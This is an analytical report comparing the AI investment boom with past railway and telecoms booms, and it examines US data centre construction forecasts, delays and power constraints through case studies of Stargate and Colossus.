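| American railways | Peak | 6% | Kedrosky |
| American railways | Average, 1870–90 | 2.24% | Van Nieuwerburgh |
| American electrification | Average, 1905–25 | 1.1% | Van Nieuwerburgh |
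| American telecoms | Peak | 1% | Kedrosky |
| American telecoms | Average, 1996–2003 | 1.10% | Van Nieuwerburgh |
| AI | Average, 2025–32, forecast | 3.63% | Van Nieuwerburgh |
| AI | 2025 | 1.2% | Kedrosky |
| AI | First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | Juniewicz |

AI is the largest American boom only if one compares a forecast for the next several years with long averages for the past. Measured by money already spent, it is about as large as the telecoms boom and well below the railways. Even the forecast is lower than the British average for 1845–50. Van Nieuwerburgh warned in an interview that his historical figures are not all measured in the same way, and that the one for American railways may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and carriages.

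Estimates of AI spending also depend on what is counted. Juniewicz counts only the part of computer spending that exceeds the earlier trend, plus data centres and networks. Counting all computing infrastructure gives about 1.5% of GDP, nearly twice as much. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that people often use the hyperscalers' capital expenditure as a proxy, but not all of it is for AI. Advisor Perspectives notes that the official figures for domestic investment exclude imported technology. Net imports of information technology had risen by almost half a percent of GDP in two years. Vanguard, an asset manager, avoids part of the problem by charting each boom's rise from zero. On that chart, American railways peak at about 1.3 and telecoms at about 1.2, while AI has reached about 1.1 in less than four years.

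### Whether AI repeats these booms

People who expect AI to end the same way can cite a base rate from Warren and Gildea's *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (2026). Of some 200 booms that needed large physical construction, three in four ended in a bust, with share prices falling by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. Established British railway shares fell by 57%, though over five years.

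*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, offers a reason for the pattern. When most of the revenue will go to a few winners, companies invest more than the result is worth to society. Suppose a market will be worth $100 billion to whichever company wins it, and $18 billion of capacity is enough to serve it. Each of five equal rivals can sensibly spend $18 billion for a one-in-five chance of winning, since that chance is worth $20 billion. Together they spend $90 billion, five times the amount needed. This can happen even if every company acts rationally, though excessive optimism would make it worse.

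Financing problems could also end the AI boom suddenly. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) notes that share prices are far higher than debt markets imply. According to Semafor's *AI spending boom could end in global bust, report says* (2026), the bank's annual report warns that lenders could cut back abruptly if returns disappoint.

Others think AI is different, for two reasons. The largest AI builders paid for their early spending mostly out of profits from other businesses, whereas the railway and fibre companies depended on outside money from the start. Customers also use AI data centres as soon as they open. Warren and Gildea estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service, and say that past busts involved building ahead of paying customers.

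The difference in financing is shrinking, since the largest AI builders now borrow heavily too. The high use of existing data centres does set AI apart from fibre, most of which lay unused, but it separates AI less clearly from the railways. In 1845 the existing lines were busy, and their dividends kept rising until July 1847, two years after share prices began to fall. Shareholders were ruined by low returns on the lines that companies had approved but not yet opened at that time.

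For AI, the comparable test is whether revenue will cover the cost of the data centres that companies have already committed to build. Warren and Gildea calculate that revenue would have to grow 64% a year over the next two years to do so. Unlike the railway shareholders, who still owed instalments on their shares after prices had collapsed, AI companies can cancel some of the chips they have ordered but not yet received.

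## The US data centre pipeline in 2025 and 2026: announced and delivered capacity

The construction record of American data centres is long enough to supply base rates for the dates AI companies announce. The best source is *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* (Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), a paper by five Federal Reserve economists. To forecast national spending on data centres, they measured how many planned projects builders abandon and how long the others take.

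### Base rates from 22 years of projects

Their data run from 2003 to September 2025 and come from Dodge Construction Network, which tracks American building projects from the first plans to completion. The economists counted a plan as abandoned if Dodge recorded it as abandoned or if construction had not started within four years. About 95% of the projects that start do so within four years.

| | All projects | Plans over $250 million |
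|---|---|---|
| Share abandoned | 33% | 30% |
| Months from plan to start, average (median) | 11 (6) | 15 (9) |
| Months from start to completion, average (median) | 9 (9) | 20 (18) |
| Number of completed projects | 715 | 48 |

Builders abandon 46% of plans for commercial buildings in general, but a smaller share of data centre plans. That share has ranged from about 20% to 45% from year to year, and the averages probably make the industry look slightly better than it is. The economists had to leave out recent plans that were still waiting to start, but kept those that had started quickly. Similarly, a large campus begun in 2024 could be among the 48 completions only if its builders finished it by September 2025.

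Project values showed no strong tendency to rise or fall between planning and completion. That would put data centres close to solar farms, which overrun by 1% on average, and far from IT projects, which overrun by 73%. The evidence is weaker than Flyvbjerg's, because the values come from Dodge's reports and nobody compared them with final accounts. The economists also mention that Dodge may narrow some values to the building alone once work begins, which could hide an overrun on the equipment.

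### From single projects to a national forecast

The economists' model starts from every project on Dodge's list. Each plan has a one-in-three chance of being dropped. The rest start construction after about 11 months, and the model spreads each project's cost evenly over its construction time. National spending in a given month is the sum of that month's spending on all projects under way. The economists ran the model 1,000 times, with a different random set of dropped plans each time.

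Construction time depends on cost:

months from start to completion = 19.15 + 2.15 × ln(cost in billions of dollars)

Construction time rises with the logarithm of a project's cost in billions of dollars. A $1 billion project takes about 19 months. The logarithm of 50 is 3.91, so a $50 billion campus takes 19.15 + 8.41, or about 28 months. If large projects also need 15 months between plan and start, a $50 billion campus announced in January 2025 would be complete in about August 2028.

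A $50 billion campus is far outside the range of the formula's data, in which nine in ten of the large plans cost less than $1.1 billion. The formula adds only a month and a half of construction time for each doubling of cost. That might hold if crews can build many halls side by side, but a campus of that size may also need its own power station or gas pipeline, which a $1 billion data centre does not. Even within the data, a tenth of the 48 large projects took 10 months or less to build, and another tenth took 35 months or more.

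The reference class is also changing quickly. Between 2019 and 2022, the average new plan was worth $114 million. In the first nine months of 2025 it was worth almost $2 billion.

### The forecast for mid-2026

In September 2025, planned data centres that had not yet been started were worth more than $1 trillion. From this the economists forecast that data centre spending would reach an annual rate of $180 billion at the end of 2025 and $370 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Their range for the second quarter, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, was $240–450 billion. The range is so wide because a few enormous plans, such as the Stargate programme led by OpenAI, go ahead in only some of the simulations.

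No official statistic covers all data centre spending, so the economists constructed one by adding spending on data centre buildings to the amount by which business spending on computers exceeded its 2015–22 trend. Repeating their calculation with newer figures tests the forecast.

Businesses spent on computers and related equipment at an annual rate of $406 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Private fixed investment*. A straight line fitted to 2015–22 would have reached $185 billion, which leaves about $220 billion for data centres. Spending on the buildings ran at an annual rate of $50.7 billion in April, according to Electrical Marketing's *Data Centers Still Sizzling with a +28.7% April YOY Spending Increase* (2026), and more than $75 billion in July, according to Axios (2026). Adding equipment and buildings gives a second-quarter total of roughly $270–290 billion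 a year, about a quarter below the central forecast but within its range.

The same calculation for the last quarter of 2025 gives $185–195 billion, slightly above the forecast of $180 billion. So the model was accurate one quarter ahead, and the error came in the first half of 2026, when spending rose by about half instead of doubling as forecast.

A delay could explain the shortfall, since spending would have been at roughly the observed level if it was following the forecast path about three months late. More abandonment could also explain it. The economists calculate that raising the abandonment rate from 33% to 45% would cut average spending by 18%, and by the same rule a rate of about 49% would produce the whole shortfall. Part of the gap may also come from measurement, since the official equipment figures omit computers that companies assemble for themselves from parts.

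The building figures support the delay explanation. Contractor's *Nonresidential Construction Spending Shows Mixed Trends Amid Data Center Boom* reports that construction spending was 28% higher in April than a year earlier and 46% higher in June. In July it was nearly 60% higher. Axios puts buildings at roughly 20% of the full cost of a data centre. At that share, $75 billion of building work implies about $375 billion of total spending once the equipment arrives, which is what the model predicted a few months earlier. However, the economists assumed a 30% share, which would imply only $250 billion.

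### The dispute over 2026

In early 2026 Sightline Climate (2026), a firm that sells data on energy projects, estimated that 30–50% of the data centre capacity due worldwide that year would not open by year-end. It tracked 777 data centres of more than 50 MW announced since 2024, totalling 190 GW. About 140 of them, with at least 16 GW, were due in 2026. Only 5 GW of that was under construction, and the other 11 GW showed no sign of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

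These figures are hard to reconcile. If 50–70% of the 16 GW (8–11 GW) opened on time, 3–6 GW would have to go from no visible construction to full operation within the year, but Axios gives typical build times of 12 to 18 months. Either delays would be much worse than Sightline forecast, or more capacity was under construction than it had found.

The figure for 2025 is more useful because that year is over. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed this year* (2026) reports that 26% of 110 projects due in 2025 slipped into 2026. That is a better record than that of the Hong Kong roads, nine in ten of which finished later than their last official plan. But the 26% excludes delays within the year, such as a data centre due in March 2025 that opened that November, so the share that missed its original month was probably higher.

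SynMax reached a similar conclusion about 2026 from satellite images, finding about 40% of projects at risk of delay, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40 percent of AI data center* (2026). At a ten-building campus in Shackelford County, Texas, due in the second half of 2026, images from early April showed six cleared plots and construction on only one. The companies involved denied that their projects were late.

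*The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Ansar, Lezak and Wolf, 2026), a paper from the University of Oxford and the commodities broker Marex, reports that half of the projects due in 2026 may face delays. This figure comes from Sightline, so it is not a third estimate.

In April, Bloomberg cited Sightline's figures for the US, which showed about 12 GW due in 2026, with 5 GW of it under construction. Within days, other outlets were reporting that half of the data centres had been cancelled, although Sightline had counted only nine cancellations.

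That count of nine cancellations is hard to reconcile with the Federal Reserve paper, in which a third of plans come to nothing, mostly because the definitions differ. Sightline counted only the cancellations it could identify, whereas the economists also treated a plan as abandoned after four years without construction. Companies seldom announce that they have given up, and projects announced since 2024 are too recent for the four-year rule to apply.

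### What the delays are a share of

In June, the research firm SemiAnalysis, which sells its own forecasts of data centre capacity, disputed the statistic in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue that Sightline used the wrong denominator, because its list included announcements that could never have met a 2026 date and missed much of the real construction. They say that the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 GW for themselves.

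The company Energy Abundance promised a 5 GW campus, with 300 MW to open in 2026, but satellite images show no work on the site. The developer Cloudburst planned a 1.2 GW campus in San Marcos, Texas, of which only 50 MW was due in 2026. Some public trackers listed all 1.2 GW for that year, so if the 50 MW building were late, it would appear as a 1.2 GW delay, 24 times the actual one.

Developers can announce data centres at little expense. By April 2026 the Texas grid operator had requests to connect more than 410 GW of new demand from large users, mostly data centres, although the state's peak demand has never exceeded about 85 GW. SemiAnalysis takes a project seriously once it has at least two of land, a source of power, and permits, and assigns the others to 2028 or later.

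On that basis, its forecasts had barely changed over six months. Its estimate of the capacity North American hyperscalers would build for themselves by the end of 2026 changed by about 1%, and its estimate for capacity that developers build and lease to others changed by less than 5%.

An invented pipeline shows how the same year can produce both results. Suppose companies announce 20 GW for a given year.

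| | Announced for the year | Careful forecast in January | Open by December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under construction by experienced builders | 9 GW | 9 GW | 8.7 GW |
| Under construction by new builders | 3 GW | 1 GW | 0.9 GW |
| Announced only | 8 GW | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 GW | 10 GW | 9.6 GW |

Of the announced capacity, 52% is late, as is 20% of the 12 GW that was under construction in January. The shortfall against the careful forecast is 4%.

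As with the baseline for road budgets, the right figure depends on who is using it. The count should include speculative projects for someone who relies on a press release, but not for a lender who joins during construction. The forecast error matters to SemiAnalysis's clients, but it is weak evidence of whether companies keep their promises, because the forecaster has already discounted the promises it did not believe.

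SemiAnalysis's own evidence also doesn't show that its forecasts are accurate. A forecast that moves by 1% in six months is stable but not necessarily accurate, and in June nobody knew how much capacity would be open in December. The firm says it correctly predicted that the cloud company CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW running by the end of 2026, but at that point the prediction had only matched CoreWeave's own target. SemiAnalysis's main criticism is still sound. The calculation from Sightline's own numbers suggests that Sightline missed a good deal of construction, and new developers' projects do slip more often, as Sightline's analyst Olivia Wang also observed.

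### The Oxford and Marex table

Ansar and colleagues call capacity that exists only in announcements "bragawatts". To show how much of it there is, they compare expected and delivered capacity in four markets and find that builders delivered 38% to 70% of what was expected. In most of these comparisons, however, the two figures measure different things.

| Market | Expected | Delivered | Ratio | What the two figures are |
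|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | Over 3,000 MW | 1,749 MW | 58% | Capacity under construction; growth in supply during 2024 |
| Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin | 467 MW | 244 MW | 52% | Forecast for the whole of 2024; first nine months of 2024 |
| Europe | 937 MW | 655 MW | 70% | Figures from different years |
| Asia-Pacific | About 4,200 MW | 1,600 MW | 38% | Average yearly growth implied by a forecast for 2030; growth in 2024 |

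The North American ratio in the table, 58%, would be about the same if every project had been on time. If builders start work at a steady rate and each data centre takes 20 months, the average for large projects in the Federal Reserve paper, then over any 12 months they would finish 12/20, or 60%, of the capacity under construction at the start.

The Asia-Pacific forecast rises from 32 GW to 57 GW in six years. That averages 4.2 GW a year, but at a constant percentage rate the first year would add only 3.2 GW. The forecast and the delivered figure also come from different property firms, which may not count the same buildings. In Europe, 655 MW seems to be the capacity delivered in 2024 and 937 MW the forecast for 2025. If so, their ratio reflects the 43% growth that the property firm CBRE expected and doesn't measure delay.

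Only the row for the five European cities compares a forecast with deliveries in the same market and year, and its delivery figures stop in September. At the same pace, full-year deliveries would have been about 325 MW, 30% below the forecast. That shortfall is substantial, but it comes from one region in one year, before most of the AI construction began.

### Nebius in New Jersey and Core Scientific in Denton

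At two projects that SemiAnalysis followed, delivery dates slipped after construction began. One is a planned 300 MW campus in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius. Its developer, DataOne, had never built a data centre in the United States. In March 2025 DataOne set out to deliver the first 50 MW in four months, using concrete parts and equipment assembled in factories. The published targets were 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year.

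Late deliveries from a few suppliers added two months. The outer building went up quickly, but installing the electrical and cooling equipment took far longer. In September an executive on the project said that all of the first 50 MW was about to be ready, but satellite images showed enough chillers for only 25 MW. That half started running around October. In mid-December workers were still installing the remaining chillers, so Nebius had about 25 MW of the 100 MW it had expected by then. SemiAnalysis estimates that the first 50 MW was complete in January or February 2026, after 10 or 11 months.

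The project took more than two and a half times the planned 4 months, but it was still fast by industry standards. At Van Nieuwerburgh's cost of $41 billion per gigawatt, 50 MW costs about $2 billion, and the Federal Reserve formula gives about 21 months for a project of that size, far longer than this one took. The five-step correction described earlier can combine the plan with this base rate. With a correlation of 0.6 between plans and outcomes, it gives 21 + 0.6 × (4 − 21), or 10.8 months, which is almost exactly the actual time. However, the right correlation is easy to find once the outcome is known, and choosing it in March 2025 would have been guesswork.

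Core Scientific's campus in Denton, Texas, which it leases to CoreWeave, was delayed for more varied reasons. In late 2024 the company planned to begin delivering capacity at its CoreWeave sites, including Denton, by the middle of 2025. In its next quarterly results it added 70 MW to the Denton plan, reported permit problems, and promised CoreWeave 250 MW in total by the end of 2025. It also had to redesign some of the infrastructure because Nvidia had changed the design of its GB200 chip system. By the summer of 2025 it was also citing weather and construction problems.

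On 29 October 2025, satellite images showed several buildings at Denton with no chillers. SemiAnalysis concluded that Core Scientific would miss its year-end target and warned its clients before CoreWeave reported its results. CoreWeave could not earn income from unfinished halls.

Solar developers rarely face delays like the Denton redesign, because a solar farm can use next year's panel with little change to the site, whereas a data centre's power and cooling have to match a particular generation of chips. At both sites, views from above showed that the chillers were still missing months after the walls were up, so an outsider can often tell that a date will slip before the company admits it.

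### Power and equipment

Shortages outside the site cause many of the longest delays. In some cities a new grid connection takes seven to ten years, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Ansar and colleagues report that builders can finish a data centre in 18 to 24 months and then leave it idle while they wait for a substation.

Developers must order equipment such as transformers early. Ansar and colleagues cite an average wait of 128 weeks, or about 29 months, for a large power transformer. Construction takes 20 months on average, so a developer who orders a transformer on the day construction starts will typically have a finished building about nine months before it arrives. Ordering nine months before construction avoids the gap, but it means paying a deposit before the project has all its permits.

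Supply will take time to increase because several of the largest manufacturers have sold their main equipment three to four years ahead, and a new factory takes two to three years to build. Hitachi Energy announced a transformer plant in Virginia in September 2025 and expects to open it in 2028. Ansar and colleagues expect the shortage to ease meaningfully in 2027–28.

Large companies avoid some delays by reserving transformers while they are still designing the site, buying from Chinese manufacturers, installing factory-built modules, and generating power on site. Knuhtsen and colleagues think this is why delays fall mainly on small developers, since suppliers give places in the queue to customers who pay in advance.

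On-site power can also cause delays. SemiAnalysis expects the Stargate campus in New Mexico to open in 2029, about two years late, because it depends on a gas pipeline that still lacks approval. Sightline found that only 3% of the data centres due in 2026 planned to rely solely on their own power, while more than half planned to use the grid and a quarter had not disclosed any source.

### Build times at the largest sites

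The Federal Reserve data contain few, if any, completed campuses of the size AI companies now plan. Epoch AI partly fills this gap by recording when large American sites start land clearing or construction, when they first operate, and when they can draw 1 GW.

*A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (GlobeSt, 2026) reports that sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, and that many are designed to reach full capacity within two years. The Federal Reserve formula gives 27 months for a 1 GW campus costing $41 billion. That is near the middle of Epoch AI's range, so the extrapolation looks better than one might expect, although some sites will be much faster or slower.

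Epoch AI's times are partly forecasts. When GlobeSt reported them in January 2026, Epoch AI expected several of the sites to reach 1 GW only later that year. Where it has no direct evidence of operation, it assumes that a building starts running 150 days after the roof is finished, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing. The power estimates it bases on cooling equipment could be too high or too low by a factor of two, depending on fan speed, but they were almost exactly right in the two cases it could check.

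The sites are also an unusually successful group, because Epoch AI tracks only places where it can see or confirm construction. Its times leave out plans that never got that far. Estimating when an announced campus will open requires both the chance that construction starts and the time it takes if it does.

### The position in autumn 2026

North American data centre capacity under construction in the second half of 2025 was nearly 6% lower than a year earlier, according to Construction Owners' *Data center boom hits late-2025 slowdown* (2026), which cites CBRE. But supply had grown by 36% and only 1.4% of the space was vacant, so demand was evidently not limiting construction.

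*September 2026 Data Center Report* (Guckes and Bell, 2026) counts $84.1 billion of American data centre projects started between January and July 2026, nearly three times as much as in the same months of 2025. The 23 projects started in July were worth only $2.7 billion in total, so the seven-month figure depends on a few very large sites that started in other months.

Developers are proposing data centres faster than builders can start them. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counts 84 proposals of more than 100 MW each in the first half of 2026. If the Federal Reserve's 30% abandonment rate for large plans holds, about 25 of the 84 will never start. According to MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises*, the data firm GlobalData found that 90% of the 583 projects announced in 2025 had not reached the construction stage, and neither had 149 of those announced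 in 2023.

The largest sites are also moving further from any past reference class. Epoch AI finds that the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continues, the record will rise about sevenfold in the 28 months the formula gives for building a $50 billion campus.

Sightline's and SemiAnalysis's forecasts for 2026 cannot be checked until the year is over. Spending in the last quarter of 2026 will also provide another test of the Federal Reserve economists' model. If companies kept announcing plans at their 2024–25 pace, the model projects spending at an annual rate of $464 billion in that quarter, about two-thirds above the second-quarter level.

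## Stargate and Colossus: two building programmes with different records

National figures average over hundreds of builders, but the AI programmes Stargate and Colossus have public records detailed enough to follow site by site. OpenAI leads Stargate, and Elon Musk's company xAI built Colossus in Memphis. Both programmes needed hundreds of megawatts quickly and had trouble getting them. Colossus 2 reached a gigawatt in about half the time Stargate's fastest site took. Another Stargate site had buildings but no electricity in November 2026.

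### Stargate's first site

OpenAI announced Stargate in January 2025 with the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. They promised to build 10 GW of computing infrastructure for $500 billion over four years (SiliconANGLE, 2025), which sets a deadline of January 2029.

It is less clear which projects count towards the 10 GW. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* reports that the first site, in Abilene, Texas, apparently went ahead outside the joint venture and without SoftBank, although OpenAI calls it a Stargate site. Builders started clearing the land there at the end of May 2024, almost eight months before the announcement. Counting projects already under way makes a programme look faster than one that starts from nothing.

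At the end of June 2025 no Stargate site was running, though Oracle had begun delivering racks to Abilene and the first building there had its chillers. The plans grew much faster than the buildings. In July Oracle and OpenAI agreed on another 4.5 GW for more than $300 billion, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture*. In September the partners named five more sites, when one building of about 100 MW was about to start running. Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025) puts the plan at that point at 7 GW and more than $400 billion over three years.

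Abilene has eight buildings of equal size. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates when they opened.

| Buildings running | Power for computing | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 MW | September 2025 |
| 2 | 206 MW | December 2025 |
| 4 | 412 MW | May 2026 |
| 6 | 618 MW | September 2026 |
| 8 | 824 MW | November 2026 (estimate) |

Oracle confirmed the 618 MW on an earnings call but gave no dates for the last two buildings. Epoch AI estimated those dates by assuming that Building 8 would take seven months from a given stage of construction, as Building 3 had.

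With cooling and other overhead, 824 MW of computing comes to about 1.2 GW. In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast that Abilene would pass 1 GW in total in July 2026. Six buildings draw only about 0.9 GW, so the campus passed 1 GW around November 2026, about twelve months after the forecast instead of eight. Epoch AI had nothing to gain from an early date, which suggests that sincere optimism is enough to cause errors of this size, although its forecast relied partly on dates that builders had filed.

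Overhead images can also make a site look further along than it is. In April 2026 Epoch AI counted four buildings as running, because the third and fourth looked complete. Oracle then wrote that 200 MW was operational, which meant two buildings. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records the correction, which moved the opening of the third and fourth buildings from 1 April to late May and of the last two from July to November. Missing chillers at Denton and in New Jersey had shown that a building could not be running, but installed chillers do not show that a building is running.

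The base rate was close for Abilene's construction time. Epoch AI estimates that the campus cost $31.2 billion, and the Federal Reserve economists' formula gives about 27 months of construction for a project of that cost. Abilene took 29 months, although it cost some thirty times as much as most of the projects the formula is based on. Epoch AI's cost estimates work out at about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power at Abilene, Colossus 2 and the New Mexico site alike, so they are no guide to whether any of the three went over budget.

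### The rest of Stargate

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists seven American sites planned to total more than 9 GW. In April 2026 only Abilene had any capacity. SoftBank's site in Milam County, Texas, had nothing running in July, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam*. Epoch AI expects the first building in Shackelford County, Texas, to start running in January 2027.

Stargate therefore had about 1.2 GW of its promised 10 GW after 22 of its 48 months. Most of a building programme's capacity arrives near the end, so this share understates its progress. Builders started work on the other six sites between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. If each site takes 28 months, all six would be finished between late 2027 and mid-2028, before the deadline.

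That calculation assumes that the sites are built as planned and get the power they need. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but gave up the extra capacity, and Microsoft took over a neighbouring 900 MW site. The New Mexico site has had a bigger problem, its power supply.

### New Mexico: two power plants, then one, then no gas

The site in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, also called Project Jupiter, will have four buildings and its own power supply, with no connection to the grid. STACK Infrastructure and BorderPlex Digital Assets are developing it, and Oracle will lease it for 18 years on OpenAI's behalf. The public schedule called for construction to start in the last quarter of 2025 and operations to begin a year later. Builders cleared the land on time.

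The developers first planned two gas-fired power plants, East and West. A plant that can emit 250 tons of a pollutant a year counts as a major source and faces a stricter federal review. Knuhtsen and colleagues found in the state's files that the developers asked for a limit of 248.90 tons of nitrogen oxides for East and 249.97 tons for West. A single plant with both limits combined would have been at almost twice the threshold.

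In December 2025 the state's environment department replied that East could emit up to 521 tons and West up to 388, and that it could not enforce limits so close to the threshold. The equipment was also uncertain, since the application for West listed 34 turbines of two makes, "depending on availability for purchase". In March 2026, after about 7,155 public comments, the department ordered a hearing and postponed its decision from April to July.

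On 27 April the developers withdrew both applications. They now proposed a single plant of up to 2.45 GW, made of Bloom Energy fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity by a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Expected emissions of nitrogen oxides fell to about 37 tons a year, but the permit process had to start again. According to Cleanview's *Stargate Project Jupiter*, Bloom could make 1 GW of fuel cells a year and hoped to reach 2 GW by the end of 2026, so the full 2.45 GW would take more than a year of its output even at the higher rate. Residents asked how they could believe a company whose story had changed. Robin (2026), writing for Oracle in *We’ve Overhauled Project Jupiter’s Power Plan*, called that a fair question.

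Fuel cells still need gas, which was to arrive through a new 17-mile pipeline, the Green Chile project. The pipeline would cost about $60 million, less than a thousandth of the $66.3 billion that Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* estimates for the campus. The pipeline company, Transwestern, signed a contract in September 2025 to start deliveries by 15 August 2026.

The route crosses land that New Mexico holds in trust. Stan (2026) reports in *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* that the state's land commissioner refused permission in March and again in July because of the project's emissions and water demands. Staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves such pipelines, objected in April that the application lacked clearance from the state's historic preservation office. Transwestern missed the deadline for obtaining it, and in May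 the commission replaced the quick approval process with a full review. On 14 August, one day before the pipeline was due, Transwestern postponed it to 1 February 2027.

The commissioner's refusals may not be final. Federal approval would let Transwestern take the land through the courts, and in 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled that this power covers state-owned land. New Mexico's attorney general has called the federal review "inadequate", according to Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review*.

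The new air permit was also delayed. News From The States reports that the hearing officer rescheduled the hearing in late July, then stepped down after opponents accused him of not being impartial. The state's Supreme Court paused the case in August. It refused to let part of the case resume (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico’s top court denies Project Jupiter request*), then lifted the pause on 17 September (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*).

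Construction of the power plant had still not begun in mid-October (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*). On 5 November, Gentin (2026) reported in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* that the developers had joined the state in asking for a later hearing. It was the first time they had wanted to slow the permit down.

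Oracle may truck the gas in. Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that trucked gas costs four times as much as pipeline gas and that Oracle has supplied a site near Salt Lake City this way for more than a year. The New Mexico site would need much more gas. The pipeline could carry 400 million cubic feet a day and a large gas trailer holds roughly half a million, so replacing the pipeline completely would take about 800 deliveries a day. Trucks might keep a first building running, though its fuel cells would still need the air permit.

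Forecasts for the site differ by two years, partly because they refer to different events.

| Source | Date | What should happen by then |
|---|---|---|
| Original public schedule | Last quarter of 2026 | Operations begin |
| Oracle, June 2026 | First half of 2027 | Delivery to the customer |
| Cleanview | Mid-2027 at the earliest | First buildings open |
| Epoch AI | End of 2028 | Whole campus complete |
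| Knuhtsen and colleagues (SemiAnalysis), June 2026 | 2029 | First power |

Oracle's date left a reasonable amount of time to construct the buildings. Abilene took 16 months from the first land clearing to its first running building, and the same pace from October 2025 would lead to February 2027. The date is unlikely because of the power supply. In early November, Oracle had less than eight months left to obtain a permit, a power plant and gas. SemiAnalysis forecasts a date about two years later, in 2029, but it made that forecast before Transwestern set a new date and before the reports of trucked gas, so 2029 may be too late.

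### Colossus: turbines before permits

xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, opened the first Colossus data centre in the summer of 2024. OODA Loop's *xAI’s Colossus 2* describes it as built "from scratch in 122 days". In fact xAI put it in a disused Electrolux appliance factory, so its crews could spend those four months on power, cooling and racks. By early September the site had computing power equal to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and by February 2025 it had twice that, according to Epoch AI. The Federal Reserve formula gives 19 months for a project of just $1 billion.

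The local grid could not supply enough power that quickly, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers and ran them without air permits, arguing that they were temporary. In June 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, acting for the civil rights organisation NAACP, gave notice that it would sue under the Clean Air Act. The county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines the next month. By then the data centre had been running for about ten months while people living nearby breathed the exhaust, so the dispute did not delay its opening.

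xAI expected to build the much larger Colossus 2 in 12 months. It began clearing land at the end of February 2025, next to an existing building, and installed turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests that the aim may have been faster approval. The same page traces three phases. The site had 239 MW of computing power in October 2025, 490 MW in April 2026 and 946 MW in June 2026. Epoch AI could check these estimates against SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing, which gives the number of chips and the power of each phase.

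With cooling included, 490 MW of computing needs about 0.7 GW of power, and 946 MW needs about 1.3 GW. Colossus 2 therefore passed 1 GW between April and June 2026, two to four months later than Epoch AI's forecast of February. Reaching 1 GW took 13 to 15.5 months from the start, 10% to 30% longer than xAI had projected. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has a similar record of delivering late but fast.

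Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on 6 November, ranks Colossus 2 second at 946 MW, behind Amazon's New Carlisle site at 1,037 MW. By late November, Epoch AI ranked it first at 1,246 MW. The increase more likely reflects a revised estimate or a newer image than 300 MW of construction in three weeks. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, and these two differ by a factor of about 1.3. It projects that Colossus 2 will reach 1,531 MW when a third building opens in February 2027.

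xAI built for its own models, but it now has customers for the capacity too. Anthropic uses Colossus 1 and, since June 2026, Colossus 2.

### Why Colossus went faster

| | Abilene | Colossus 2 | New Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land clearing began | May 2024 | February 2025 | October 2025 |
| Time to first computing power | 16 months | 8 months | None after 13 months |
| Size of first phase | 103 MW | 239 MW | – |
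| Computing power added per month after that | 55 MW | 90 MW | – |
| Time to 1 GW in total | About 29 months | 13–15.5 months | – |
| Build time from the Federal Reserve formula | 27 months | 27 months | 28 months |

The choice of site probably accounts for much of the difference. Cleanview reports that crews working around the clock took six months to put up the first building at Abilene. Colossus 2 started in an existing building, which could explain most of its eight-month lead in reaching first power. That explains less of why Colossus 2 also grew about 60% faster afterward.

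Sites also differ in their access to power. Abilene had a 200 MW substation, built in 2022, that could supply its first two buildings. For its Memphis site, xAI could put turbines in a neighbouring state. The New Mexico site had no grid connection or gas line, and an elected official opposed the only route. Access to power is the only one of the possible explanations that fits all three sites.

Ownership explains the programmes' different records less well. At Colossus one company chose the site, bought the chips and decided which legal risks to take. At Abilene a developer called Crusoe builds, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, so every change needs agreement among companies with different interests. That could have slowed Abilene. But the New Mexico site has the same tenant and customer as Abilene and is not yet running, while Abilene is, so the number of partners cannot explain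 the difference between those two sites.

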